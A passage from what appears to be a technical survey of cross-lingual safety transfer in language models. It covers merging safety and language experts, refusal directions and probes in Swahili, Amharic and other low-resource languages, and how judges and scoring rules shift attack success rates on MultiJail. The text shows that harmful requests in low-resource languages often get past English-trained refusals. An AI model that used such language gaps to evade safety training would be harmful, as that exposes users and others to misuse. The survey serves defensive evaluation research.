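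The researchers then examined which weights had changed most. In the language experts, these were mainly attention weights in the first and last few layers. In the math experts, the first half of the model barely changed. Resetting a math expert's first five and last two layers to their original values did not make it worse at math, so those layers could be replaced with the language expert's layers.

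The explanation, which LASA also assumes, is that the outer layers convert text in each language to and from a representation that the middle layers share across languages. If so, a math skill learned in English should work in Swahili once the outer layers handle Swahili better. The standard version takes the outer layers from the language expert and the middle layers from the math expert. A few layers between them can be averages of the two experts' layers, though this made no significant difference in the experiments.

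The table shows average percent accuracy on grade-school math in each language. The two merging columns use the best settings found for each method.

| Language | Original | Language expert | Math expert | Plain averaging | Layer swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
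| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 40.1 |

Swapping always beat averaging, but it clearly beat the English math expert only in Swahili and Telugu. In Japanese, the math expert alone did better. Fine-tuning on Swahili and math data together reached 32.1%, almost the same as swapping. Swapping's main advantage is that developers can try many combinations of finished experts without further training.

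### Swapping in safety

Shin and Hwang applied the idea to safety, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had both already gone through alignment training. They trained the safety expert on 2,000 English safety examples. They trained the Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu experts on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions each, with no safety data added.

Their method chooses the layers automatically. It can work on whole layers or treat each layer's attention block and MLP as separate modules. For each module $m$, it measures how much an expert changed the weights relative to their original size, then divides by the total over all modules:

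$$n_m = \frac{\lVert \theta_m - \theta_m^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert \theta_m^{\text{base}}\rVert} \qquad p_m = \frac{n_m}{\sum_j n_j} \qquad d_m = p_m^{\text{safe}} - p_m^{\text{lang}}$$

If $d_m$ is above 0.001, the merged model takes the module from the safety expert. If it is below −0.001, the module comes from the language expert. Otherwise, the method averages the two. Llama has 64 such modules, so the mean share is about 0.016. A module with 0.018 of the safety expert's change and 0.015 of the language expert's would come from the safety expert, while the method would average a module with shares of 0.0158 and 0.0153.

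This rule treats the size of a change as a sign of its importance, but a module can change a lot without affecting refusals. Taking a module from the language expert also discards all of the safety expert's changes to that module.

The next table shows the percentage of the Llama models' answers on MultiJail that Qwen3Guard judged unsafe. "Task arithmetic" adds the vectors across the whole model, and "fixed swap" takes the bottom eight and top four layers from the language expert.

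| Model | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.1 | 36.6 | 14.7 | 42.8 | 32.6 |
| Language expert | 54.8 | 36.9 | 17.8 | 41.8 | 37.8 |
| English safety expert | 12.4 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 24.9 | 16.0 |
| Joint training | 35.9 | 22.2 | 12.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 20.6 | 26.4 | 13.0 | 31.8 | 23.0 |
| TIES | 41.0 | 19.7 | 11.4 | 25.4 | 24.4 |
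| Fixed swap | 21.7 | 23.2 | 14.9 | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| Automatic, by layer | 11.8 | 24.8 | 13.6 | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Automatic, by module | 15.6 | 22.3 | 13.1 | 26.4 | 19.3 |

Both automatic versions had lower averages than joint training and the other merges. The comparison with joint training may be unfair, because 2,000 safety examples would make up less than 3% of the combined data if the researchers used both sets in full. A mixture with a larger share of safety examples might have done better.

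Most of the advantage over the fixed swap comes from Korean, which has far more text available than the other three languages. The layer-by-layer version cut the unsafe rate by 10 points in Korean but made the Bengali model slightly less safe. The expected pattern of large safety changes in the middle layers and large language changes in the outer ones was also clearest in Korean, and weaker in Bengali and Swahili. Shin and Hwang see this as a reason to select layers automatically, but in Bengali, a fixed swap that took six bottom layers instead of eight from the language expert gave an unsafe rate of 17.8%, lower than either automatic version, with little loss of general ability.

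TIES did well in three languages but left the Korean model less safe than the original. The Korean expert's learning rate was at least six times that of the other language experts, so its task vector may have been larger. TIES resolves conflicts in favor of the larger change, so it could have removed much of the safety vector.

On Qwen, the language experts gave unsafe answers 32.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the original model. The automatic versions lowered this to between 21.5% and 21.8%, which reversed the increase from language training but left the model hardly any safer than the original. The fixed swap did equally well, at 21.5%.

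These figures depend heavily on the judge. A second judge, based on Gemma 3, rated 55.9% of the original Llama model's Swahili answers as unsafe, compared with 14.7% for Qwen3Guard. By the Gemma judge's ratings, the fixed swap and both automatic versions were tied on Llama, at 31.4 to 31.5%. People also labeled answers to 50 prompts in each language, reading GPT-5's Korean translations. In Swahili, Qwen3Guard's labels matched theirs 70% of the time and the Gemma judge's labels 64% of the time. Shin and Hwang report no refusal rates for harmless prompts.

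### Whether the language experts added anything

On Llama, the English safety expert was safer than any merged model, so the argument for merging depends on language ability. These are the Llama models' average accuracies, in percent, on tests of knowledge (MMMLU), reading (BELEBELE) and math (MGSM). The MMMLU averages cover only Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

| Model | MMMLU | BELEBELE | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
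| Original | 37.3 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
| Language expert | 35.3 | 56.3 | 48.8 |
| English safety expert | 34.6 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
| Joint training | 35.2 | 55.5 | 46.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 35.7 | 55.7 | 50.0 |
| Automatic, by layer | 36.0 | 56.2 | 50.2 |
| Automatic, by module | 36.2 | 55.8 | 50.7 |

(The paper gives the original model's reading average as 50.1%, but its results for the four languages average 55.1%.)

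The language experts did slightly better than the original model on the reading test and worse on the other two. The automatic merges scored 1 to 2 points higher than the safety expert, but their unsafe rates were also about 3 points higher. The experiment therefore shows that merging can repair a language expert, but not that it can combine safety with a real gain in language ability.

Such gains are possible with more training. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) continued Gemma 3's pretraining on about 433 million tokens of Chichewa and English text, fine-tuned the result on instructions, and merged it with Google's instruction-tuned model. The merged 4B model averaged 50.9% on Chichewa benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for Google's version. Zamir and colleagues write that the merge preserves the safety behavior of Google's model, but these benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning,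 translation and truthfulness, not refusals. We would learn more about merging by testing this model on harmful Chichewa requests than by running another test with weak language experts.

### What merging requires

All of these methods need experts that started from the same base. Two models trained from different random starting points can perform the same function with different neurons, so averaging their weights position by position would produce nonsense. The chat vector also requires both the base and chat versions of a model, and some developers release only the chat version. Microsoft, for example, withheld the base versions of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons. ElChat avoids this requirement, but the new tokens it adds for the target language prevent it from merging the input and output vocabularies.

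Experts may also become too different to combine. Bandarkar and colleagues trained theirs only briefly, and they don't know how much more training would make layer swapping fail or how well the original model must handle a language for the method to work.

Merging also requires building a language expert. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) points out that, without merging, communities working on a low-resource language have to repeat the adaptation each time a better instruction-tuned model appears. Merging can save this work if the new model has the same base model as the language expert, but a new base model requires a new language expert.

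A merge is fixed before the model receives a prompt, so a model with Swahili outer layers uses them for Korean prompts too. One alternative is to keep a small add-on for each language and load the right one when needed. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that this preserved translation quality without a full copy of the model for each language, though managing many add-ons makes the system more complicated to run. *Incremental Multilingual Text2Cypher with Adapter Combination* (2026) studied turning questions into database queries, and tested a small network that dynamically sets the weight of each language's add-on.

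For future work, Shin and Hwang suggest choosing layers according to context. For safety, this could mean using more of the safety expert when a request looks harmful and more of the language expert otherwise. The system would then need to reliably recognize harmful requests in the target language, as LASA's interpreter must.

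## How transfer depends on multilingual pretraining

Every method that uses English as an anchor depends on what the model learned about the target language in pretraining. To refuse a harmful request in Swahili, a model has to understand the request, represent it as harmful in a form shared with English, and write a refusal in Swahili. A model can meet all three conditions and still comply if nothing in its training connected Swahili requests with refusing. Anchored methods can supply this connection, but they do much less for a model that can't tell harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones. Studies from 2026 differ on how common that problem is, probably because they used different harmless prompts.

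### Three conditions that can fail separately

Small models often fail to understand requests in low-resource languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four open models with 3B to 14B parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of harmful requests in English, but only 10.0 to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a harmless answer by accident.

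More capable models lose this accidental protection. In the same study, four commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, received harmful requests with a link to a web page that directly supported the request. Among the requests for which a model had opened the page when asked in English, the rate of harmful answers rose from 45.2% in English to between 66.0% and 83.9% in six other languages.

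The commercial models also became less selective in Igbo. They opened the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, but the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. They evidently understood many of the Igbo requests, since they helped with them. Their behavior alone can't show whether they missed the harm or recognized it and did not act on it.

A model can recognize that a prompt is harmful and still fail to write a suitable refusal. After English-only training, Krasnodębska and colleagues' 8B model refused most harmful Slovak prompts but seldom answered in Slovak. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports a more extreme case with Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic. A classifier on the model's hidden states flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, and the researchers used the refusal direction to steer the model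 on each flagged prompt. Yet 52.1% of all the harmful prompts were flagged but still not refused.

Many of those answers may have been garbled rather than harmful, because the automatic judge counted garbled answers as non-refusals. Native speakers who read the same model's Amharic output for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reported that the script was severely corrupted. In one example, the model answered an Amharic question in Chinese.

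### African languages and the English refusal direction

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* looks in the hidden states for signs that a model recognizes harm, so its main results do not depend on how well the model writes. Its dataset contains harmful questions in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English test set, then wrote a second version of each question in more natural local language.

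For each language, the researchers computed a vector $r_t$ in the same way as a refusal direction. They then measured how much of the English refusal direction $r_{\text{en}}$ it contains:

$$\text{retained share} = 100\cdot\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_t}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

The share is 100% if the two vectors are the same and 0% if they are perpendicular. It is negative if $r_t$ points partly in the opposite direction. These are the percentages at layer 16 for the corrected translations:

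| Model | Hausa | Twi | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −0.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.6 | 5.8 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 8.6 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Swahili in Llama is the only case above 10%. This internal signal is consistent with Llama's behavior, since the native speakers also found that the model refused better in Swahili than in the other African languages.

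The researchers plotted the hidden states of a fourth model, AfriqueQwen, which had further pretraining on African languages but no safety training. It knew Hausa and Swahili better than Twi and Amharic, but it complied with harmful requests even in English. Further pretraining in a language therefore doesn't produce refusals by itself.

The low percentages may understate how much of the harm signal is shared across languages. The safe prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel text for Twi, and general instruction data for the other languages. Each vector therefore also contains differences between datasets, which could hide a shared signal. The study also measured these shares at a single layer, and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* showed that such a comparison can miss a signal at other layers.

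The study also has no comparison language in which the models are known to refuse well, so it's unclear what share to expect when transfer works. According to the study, there is no suitable language with a moderate amount of text for models of this size. Thai would have been a candidate for Llama, since Llama complied with only 10.0% of harmful Thai prompts in Wang and colleagues' test.

The locally adapted questions gave nearly the same directions as the translations, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. The researchers take this as a sign that the models represent the meaning of both versions but do not connect it to refusing. However, they computed both directions by subtracting the same average for safe prompts, which makes the directions more similar regardless of what the models represent.

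### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Balani and Panda tested whether the choice of harmless prompts changes the result. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on hidden states, with English prompts only and then applied it to machine translations into nine languages. They did this with two sets of prompts:

- The easy set combines harmful instructions from AdvBench with everyday Alpaca instructions.
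- The hard set comes from XSTest, in which harmful and harmless prompts have similar wording. A question about killing a person and one about killing a computer process would be such a pair. (The paper describes both groups as safe, but XSTest's 200 contrast prompts are the unsafe ones.)

They report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the steering experiments. Pairing each of the hard set's 200 harmful prompts with each of its 250 harmless ones gives 50,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the share in which the harmful prompt gets the higher score. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B and for Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

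| Language | Resource level | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | anchor | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
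| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On Qwen, switching to the hard set lowered scores by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages and by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource languages. On Aya, scores in low-resource languages fell by 0.17 to 0.37. In Amharic, the probe ordered about 28,000 of Qwen's 50,000 pairs correctly. Guessing would get about 25,000 right, and the confidence interval includes chance. In Swahili and Telugu, the signal was much weaker than in English but clearly present.

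Bad translation could produce the same pattern, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same score, about 68 out of 100, but the losses on Qwen were 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. These results make bad translation an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, but they don't rule it out, because a single mistranslated word can turn a harmless XSTest prompt into a harmful one while hardly changing the match score. The translation model was also small, with 600 million parameters.

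The number of tokens per word is another possible cause of the loss. Qwen's tokenizer produces 8.19 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English prompt, but only 1.07 in Mandarin. Resource level still predicted the loss after the researchers controlled for translation quality, but not significantly once they also controlled for the number of tokens. Hindi uses about as many tokens as Amharic in Qwen but lost far less, so tokenization can't be the only cause. Nine languages are too few to separate its effect from that of resource level.

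The comparison between the two sets is also imperfect because the harmful prompts and the layer changed along with the harmless prompts. For each set, Balani and Panda used the layer that worked best in English, which on Qwen was layer 13 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard one. Another layer might have given better results in Swahili.

### Why another study found the harm signal intact

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures*, Aziz and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the models they studied usually represent harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. The models refused harmful prompts only about half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, yet a direction from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts well.

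Their harmless prompts were translated Alpaca instructions, as in Balani and Panda's easy set. The two studies therefore agree where their tests overlap, including for Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B, but they interpret the easy result differently. A model may need only one or two familiar words to tell a request for bomb instructions from a request for a recipe. Even prompt length helps. When Balani and Panda scored prompts by token count alone, the AUROC was 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534 on the hard one.

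Judging by Aziz and colleagues' data, the models seem to have understood little in some of these languages. Before steering, Qwen scored 26.2% in Amharic and 26.9% in Swahili on a four-option knowledge test, where guessing would give 25%. These scores may understate its ability, since Qwen averaged 43.3% in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese in the LASA experiments. But if they are roughly right, the model probably separated the prompts more by topic than by what the user was asking for.

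Recognizing a topic can still help a model refuse. Aziz and colleagues showed this on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The unmodified models refused 6.0 to 16.2% of these prompts. When a classifier decided when to apply steering, the models refused 60.4 to 88.7%, and the classifier missed about 5% of the harmful prompts. The models therefore contained a usable signal that they did not normally use to refuse.

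Neither this test nor the main experiment included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Balani and Panda argue that adjusting a classifier's threshold can recover many refusals even if the signal is weak. The AUC on easy prompts can't show whether the signal is weak or strong, because even a weak one may be enough to separate prompts about weapons from prompts about recipes.

Most likely, these models recognize dangerous topics in most of the languages tested, but are much worse at judging intent within a topic in Swahili and Telugu, and perhaps can't do it at all in Amharic. Balani and Panda did not measure refusals, so it's unknown how often this leads a model to refuse a harmless Swahili question or answer a harmful one.

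The signal is also incomplete in English. In *The Entanglement Wall*, which Balani and Panda cite, a probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.59 and 0.69 when harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic and form. That probe was a difference of averages, like the direction Aziz and colleagues used, whereas Balani and Panda trained a more flexible classifier. If a model doesn't represent a distinction in English, anchoring other languages to English can't create it in them.

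### Shared features and late safety signals

*When Safety Speaks a Language* examines where in the network languages share safety information. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many directions called features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of eight languages, at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers picked the five features most closely associated with harmful answers and five associated with harmless ones.

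Overlap is the number of features two languages share divided by the number of distinct features in their two lists. If each list has five features and three are shared, the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. In Llama and Gemma, overlap was highest in the middle layers. The features were most informative about harm in later layers, at layers 26 to 31 of Llama for every language except English, which peaked at layer 19. In Qwen, overlap was highest in the late layers, reaching 0.515 between Arabic and Russian.

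LASA's rule chose a relatively later layer in Qwen than in Llama. A method that acts on the layer with the most sharing across languages may therefore miss the strongest safety signal in some models.

English shared the fewest features with other languages, and its overlap with any of them in the late layers never exceeded 0.125. This seems to contradict the success of English as an anchor, but five features per language is a small sample. The researchers also chose the features for predicting the model's answer, which is different from recognizing that a request is harmful. The eight languages included Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian but no low-resource language, so the study can't settle the dispute about Swahili and Amharic.

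One study measured how much editing safety features damages a model's writing in the target language. After the features associated with harmful answers to Hindi prompts were removed, 76 to 79% of answers from Llama and Qwen were fully fluent. In these two models, the harm features pointed in similar directions to the features that identify Hindi. In Gemma, where the two kinds of features were nearly unrelated, 95% of answers were fully fluent. In another experiment on Qwen, replacing Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones lowered the share of text in Vietnamese by 61 percentage points.

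### What an English anchor can add

If a harmful and a harmless prompt produce the same hidden states, a model has to treat them the same way. The AUROCs give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and the model refuses every prompt above the midpoint between their averages:

| AUROC | Example on Qwen | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
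|---|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | French | 96% | 4% |
| 0.79 | Swahili, Telugu | 72% | 28% |
| 0.56 | Amharic | 54% | 46% |

Moving the threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other. A model may contain information that this probe does not detect, so these are not hard limits. But they show how a method could reach a very low attack success rate in Amharic mostly by refusing everything that sounds dangerous.

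Steering doesn't add any knowledge of a language to the model. It can help in a language like Javanese, where a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones but seldom refuses them. If the model can't distinguish them, steering can only increase refusals of both. Conditional steering and LASA have the same limit, because each relies on a classifier applied to the model's existing hidden states. Sparse Weight Editing can't change only the responses to harmful prompts if harmless prompts produce the same features.

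Training on translated prompts can add a little knowledge of the target language. For example, MPO's translated pairs include refusals in Bengali, which help the model learn to write them. In self-distillation, the teacher gets the prompts in English and may identify exactly which of two requests is harmful. But if the student can't distinguish the Amharic versions, it will learn a compromise between the teacher's two responses. The MLC loss can do more because it changes the hidden states directly, which might create the missing distinction. However, its training set had only 2,835 prompts per language, far too few to teach a model a language it can barely process.

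In a held-out language, the model doesn't get even this small amount of new text, so transfer depends entirely on what it already knows. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that English training against toxicity transferred best to languages in which the model could match sentences with their English translations.

Merging is the exception, because a language expert can add knowledge from additional pretraining, as the Chichewa model from *BYOL* did. It is still unclear whether safety from the other model then extends to the newly learned language.

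### An experiment that would isolate pretraining

These studies compare finished models, which differ in much more than their pretraining languages. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts, Llama 38.6% and Qwen 22.9%. Gemma may have seen more Swahili text, but its safety training, tokenizer and architecture also differ. Developers rarely publish how much text they used in each language, so Aziz and colleagues estimated resource level from each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. By that measure, Swahili is equally low-resource for all three models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* acknowledges that pretraining data, alignment or architecture could explain the differences between its models.

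To isolate the effect of pretraining languages, researchers would compare base models that differ only in those languages and have the same architecture, tokenizer and total amount of text. One would be pretrained without Swahili. In others, Swahili would replace English text in increasing amounts, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the total. Another could include a related language, such as Zulu, but no Swahili. Each model would then go through the same English safety training, once with an anchored objective such as MSD or MLC and once without.

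The tests would have to measure the three conditions separately. Reading-comprehension questions in Swahili would test understanding. A probe trained in English would test recognition, using harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, translated by native speakers. Native speakers would also count how often the model refuses each kind of prompt and check whether the refusals are readable Swahili.

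If the anchor mainly activates knowledge the model already has, the anchored objective should do little for a model pretrained without Swahili text except make it refuse more requests of every kind. The objective should help most with an intermediate amount of Swahili text, where the probe works but English training alone does not yet produce refusals. With more Swahili text, English training might be enough by itself. If the anchored objective instead worked equally well with any amount of Swahili text, and the models still answered harmless Swahili questions, pretraining would matter less than the probe studies suggest.

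Further pretraining of one base model on different languages would approximate pretraining several models from scratch, with less compute. Shen and colleagues' test with ALMA came close to this, but they used ordinary SFT on translated data instead of an anchored method, and they did not measure recognition of harm. AfriqueQwen would be a good starting point for a new test because it has had no safety training. Researchers could apply the same anchored training to AfriqueQwen and to the model it was built from, then compare the two in Hausa and Swahili.

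## How the methods compare on held-out languages and under different scoring

Published attack success rates for the same method can differ enormously. Four teams trained Qwen2.5-7B with MPO and tested it in Swahili on MultiJail. Their ASRs, in percent, were:

| Study | Swahili in the training data | Before MPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (MPO) | yes | 98.10 | 92.38 |
| Qin and colleagues (MSD) | no | 99.05 | 56.51 |
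| Yang and colleagues (LASA) | no | 56 | 46 |
| Bu and colleagues (MLC) | yes | 30.79 | 0.32 |

The rates differed by up to 68 points before any training, so much of the spread must come from scoring. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because a single team trains and scores every method in the same way. But that team usually has its own method to promote, and in all four of these papers that method had the lowest average ASR.

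### Re-runs of MPO and SDRRL

The MSD and MLC papers both include MPO and SDRRL as baselines and test them in the same ten MultiJail languages. The table gives average ASRs in percent. The averages for the MLC paper combine its trained and held-out languages.

| Paper | Model | Untrained | SDRRL | MPO | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | Llama-2-7B | 22.03 | 11.18 | 19.68 | 2.48 |
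| | Llama-3-8B | 21.21 | 12.61 | 11.84 | 2.03 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.26 | 16.25 | 14.86 | 5.94 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 21.68 | 14.16 | 12.44 | 10.04 |
| MLC | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.67 | 12.63 | 3.90 | 0.60 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 4.25 | 24.54 | 3.08 | 0.35 |

SDRRL made all four models safer in the MSD paper, but in the MLC paper it barely affected Qwen and made Gemma much less safe. Gemma's ASR rose from 4.38% to 20.19% in the training languages and from 4.13% to 28.89% in the held-out ones. Even in English it rose from 1.27% to 33.65%.

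Unsafe training data probably didn't cause this, because SDRRL trains a model on its own English answers, and Gemma answered about 96% of Bu and colleagues' English test prompts safely before SDRRL training. The training seems to have damaged the models more broadly, since accuracy on the English MMLU test fell from 74.34% to 51.90% for Gemma and from 76.37% to 31.57% for Qwen.

One possible cause is the mix of training data. SDRRL's developers used general instructions, but Bu and colleagues used only prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and kept the translation and sentence-completion exercises. A model trained on this mix might translate or continue a harmful prompt instead of refusing it. Qin and colleagues also used only safety prompts for SDRRL, taken from XSafety. Their version reduced Llama-3's accuracy on the MMMLU knowledge test from 48.17% to 34.28%, but left Qwen-3's almost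 unchanged.

### Why rDPO beat MPO in one paper and lost in another

The rankings of other methods also change between papers. rDPO is a variant of DPO designed to tolerate wrongly labeled preference pairs. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, rDPO left the average ASR at 33.34%, slightly worse than no training, while MPO reduced it to 5.98%. In the MSD paper, rDPO did better than MPO on Llama-3-8B, with an ASR of 6.09% compared with 11.84%. It also beat MPO on Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, but not on Qwen-3.

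The next table breaks down the Llama-3 results from the MSD paper. The ASRs are for MultiJail, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | ASR, four trained languages | ASR, six held-out languages | ASR, Swahili (held out) | ASR, Javanese (held out) | MMMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 28.9 | 69.5 | 39.4 | 48.2 |
| DPO | 3.3 | 11.9 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 41.5 |
| rDPO | 2.9 | 8.3 | 29.5 | 10.8 | 22.9 |
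| SDRRL | 7.5 | 16.0 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 34.3 |
| MPO | 11.5 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 47.9 |
| On-policy MSD | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 48.2 |

rDPO's lower ASR came with a large loss elsewhere. Its MMMLU accuracy in Swahili fell from 36.43% to 3.20%, far below chance, so the model seldom gave a usable answer. Yet its score on Swahili math problems stayed at 30.40%, so it hadn't lost its Swahili. It may have refused many of the knowledge questions or ignored the required answer format. MPO preserved MMMLU accuracy and did better than rDPO in Swahili, the least safe language at the start.

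Oddly, MPO lowered ASR in the held-out languages but raised it in the trained ones. In Bengali, for which it had training pairs, ASR rose from 13.97% to 22.22%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, MPO made Llama-3.1 safer in every language tested.

The training data are a likely reason. Zhao and colleagues had the model itself write refusals in English, then machine-translated the resulting 100 preference pairs. For the MSD paper, GPT-4o wrote both the safe and the unsafe responses directly in each training language. Cleaner pairs should help rDPO and make MPO's tolerance of bad translations less valuable.

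Using refusals written by GPT-4o instead of by the model itself may also have lowered MPO's target, which is the model's original English reward gap. A model gives its own refusals a higher probability than those from another source, so this gap was probably smaller with GPT-4o's refusals. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a low target made Llama less safe than it was without training.

Two other results fit this explanation. When Bu and colleagues trained MPO on the refusals supplied with PKU-SafeRLHF, its safety rate in English fell from 93.33% to 81.11% on Qwen and from 95.56% to 89.44% on Gemma. When Qin and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's responses with Qwen3-32B's, the trained Qwen-3-8B's ASR on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts rose more with MPO (from 9.08% to 13.04%) than with DPO (from 18.90% to 21.28%). However, MPO trained on GPT-4o's responses cut Qwen-3's English ASR on MultiJail from 13.65%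 to 2.22%, so a low target can't have been a problem on every model. Measuring the English gaps on the new data would test the idea, but neither team reports them.

Tuning may have contributed too. Qin and colleagues searched the same batch sizes and learning rates for every training method, but they don't list MPO's $\beta$, which sets the target gap, among the settings they tuned. The change from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 could also matter, though rankings can differ even between studies that both use Llama 3.1. Zhao and colleagues found MPO better than ORPO on all three of their benchmarks, while Yang and colleagues found ORPO better on HarmBench (4.3% to 7.6%, lower is better).

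### How studies count invalid answers

On MultiJail, the MPO (Zhao et al.), MSD (Qin et al.) and MLC (Bu et al.) papers all use GPT-4o to label answers as safe, unsafe or invalid. The MPO and MSD papers count invalid answers as successful attacks. The MLC paper does not state its rule, but its results suggest that it leaves invalid answers out of the attack success rate.

The MSD and MLC papers both report ASR for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over the nine languages other than Swahili, it was 11.5% in the MSD paper and 10.7% in the MLC paper, and both papers report 7.30% in English. In Swahili, however, the MSD paper reports 99.05% and the MLC paper 30.79%. A difference in the papers' counting rules would produce this pattern if the model's answers were mostly broken in Swahili but readable in the other languages.

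It would also explain a strange result for MPO in the MLC paper. After training, Qwen's safety rate in Swahili was only 4.44% on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts (8 of 180 answers), but its ASR on MultiJail was 0.32% (1 of 315).

GPT-4o judged the answers on both datasets, but with different instructions. For PKU-SafeRLHF, it was told to consider helpful information as well as harmlessness, so a meaningless answer could be harmless and still score too low to count as safe. For MultiJail, it could label a meaningless answer invalid, which would leave that answer out of the ASR. Both figures make sense if nearly all of the Swahili answers were broken text. The 0.32% would then mean that the model rarely gave usable harmful help, not that it had learned to refuse.

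The "safe" and "invalid" labels overlap. The instructions for MultiJail define an answer as safe if it contains nothing unsafe, and as invalid if it is irrelevant or not a natural sentence. Harmless nonsense fits both definitions, so GPT-4o could give it either label.

Qin and colleagues give separate figures for unsafe and invalid answers in Swahili, but only for the two Qwen models after MSD training. These are percentages of all answers on MultiJail:

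| Model | Version of MSD | Unsafe | Invalid | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | off-policy | 13.65 | 39.68 | 53.33 |
| | on-policy | 5.71 | 27.62 | 33.33 |
| Qwen-3-8B | off-policy | 6.67 | 57.14 | 63.81 |
| | on-policy | 6.67 | 60.95 | 67.62 |

On Qwen-3, off-policy and on-policy MSD each produced 21 unsafe answers out of 315. Off-policy MSD had a slightly lower ten-language average (9.90% compared with 10.04%) only because it gave fewer invalid Swahili answers. Without those answers, on-policy MSD has the lower average, at about 3.9% compared with 4.2%.

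The researchers argue that these invalid answers reflect weak Swahili rather than weak safety. In their example, a user asks in Swahili about prostituting a family member. The untrained Qwen-3 reasons in English that the question is about money for a wedding, then repeats a few Swahili words. After MSD training, the model's English reasoning identifies the request as harmful, but its Swahili answer is still incoherent. Qin and colleagues label the untrained model's reasoning unsafe, although it looks more like a misunderstanding. They also give no split for the untrained models, so it's unclear how many harmful Swahili answers MSD prevented.

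Which counting rule is better depends on the purpose. An incoherent answer poses no misuse risk, but it is also useless to a Swahili speaker. Papers could address both concerns by reporting unsafe, invalid and safe answers separately.

### How much the judge matters

Qin and colleagues had two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, score the same answers to their PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The table shows the average ASR over ten languages, in percent.

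| Training | Qwen-3: GPT-4o | Qwen-3: GPT-5.5 | Qwen-3: GLM-5.2 | Llama-3: GPT-4o | Llama-3: GPT-5.5 | Llama-3: GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.08 | 17.15 | 19.62 | 15.82 | 12.17 | 15.33 |
| rDPO | 18.70 | 14.24 | 14.61 | 6.44 | 1.41 | 3.70 |
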